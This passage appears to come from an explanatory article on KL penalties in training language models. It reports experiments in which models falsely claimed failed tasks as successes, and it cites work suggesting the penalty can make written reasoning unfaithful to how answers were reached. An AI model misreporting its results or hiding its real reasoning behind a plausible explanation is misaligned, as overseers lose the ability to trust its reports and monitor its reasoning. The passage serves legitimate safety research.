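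The penalty helped the 7-billion-parameter model more. In 19 pairs of runs, the standard deviation fell from 28 to 9 points, the share of failures that the model falsely claimed as successes fell from 27% to 14%, and the model solved slightly more puzzles. On a different task, finding shortest paths, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Other model families, including Gemma and Phi, did not show such a large spread even without the penalty.

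This experiment comes closest to using the penalty as a safety mechanism. Feng and colleagues named the behaviour they wanted to keep, started from a model that had it, fixed the coefficient at 0.04 before seeing the results and measured the outcome over many runs. They had no theory for choosing that value, and a small sweep found a clear effect at 0.02 but not at 0.01. They point out that if developers can define and score a behaviour, rewarding it directly is the more obvious choice. The penalty is most useful for behaviour that developers cannot list or score, but without a measurement they cannot tell whether it has worked.

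Some people hope the penalty will also keep a model's written reasoning readable, so they can check it for signs of misbehaviour. The early experiments support this indirectly, since policies wrote gibberish without a penalty but ordinary sentences with one. But readable reasoning can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Feng and colleagues cite a preliminary investigation from June 2026 by Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom, whose title states that KL penalties can increase unfaithful reasoning. This could plausibly happen because the reward changes which answers the model gives, while the penalty favours explanations that resemble the reference model's. A model could therefore learn a new way of reaching its answers and go on describing the old one.
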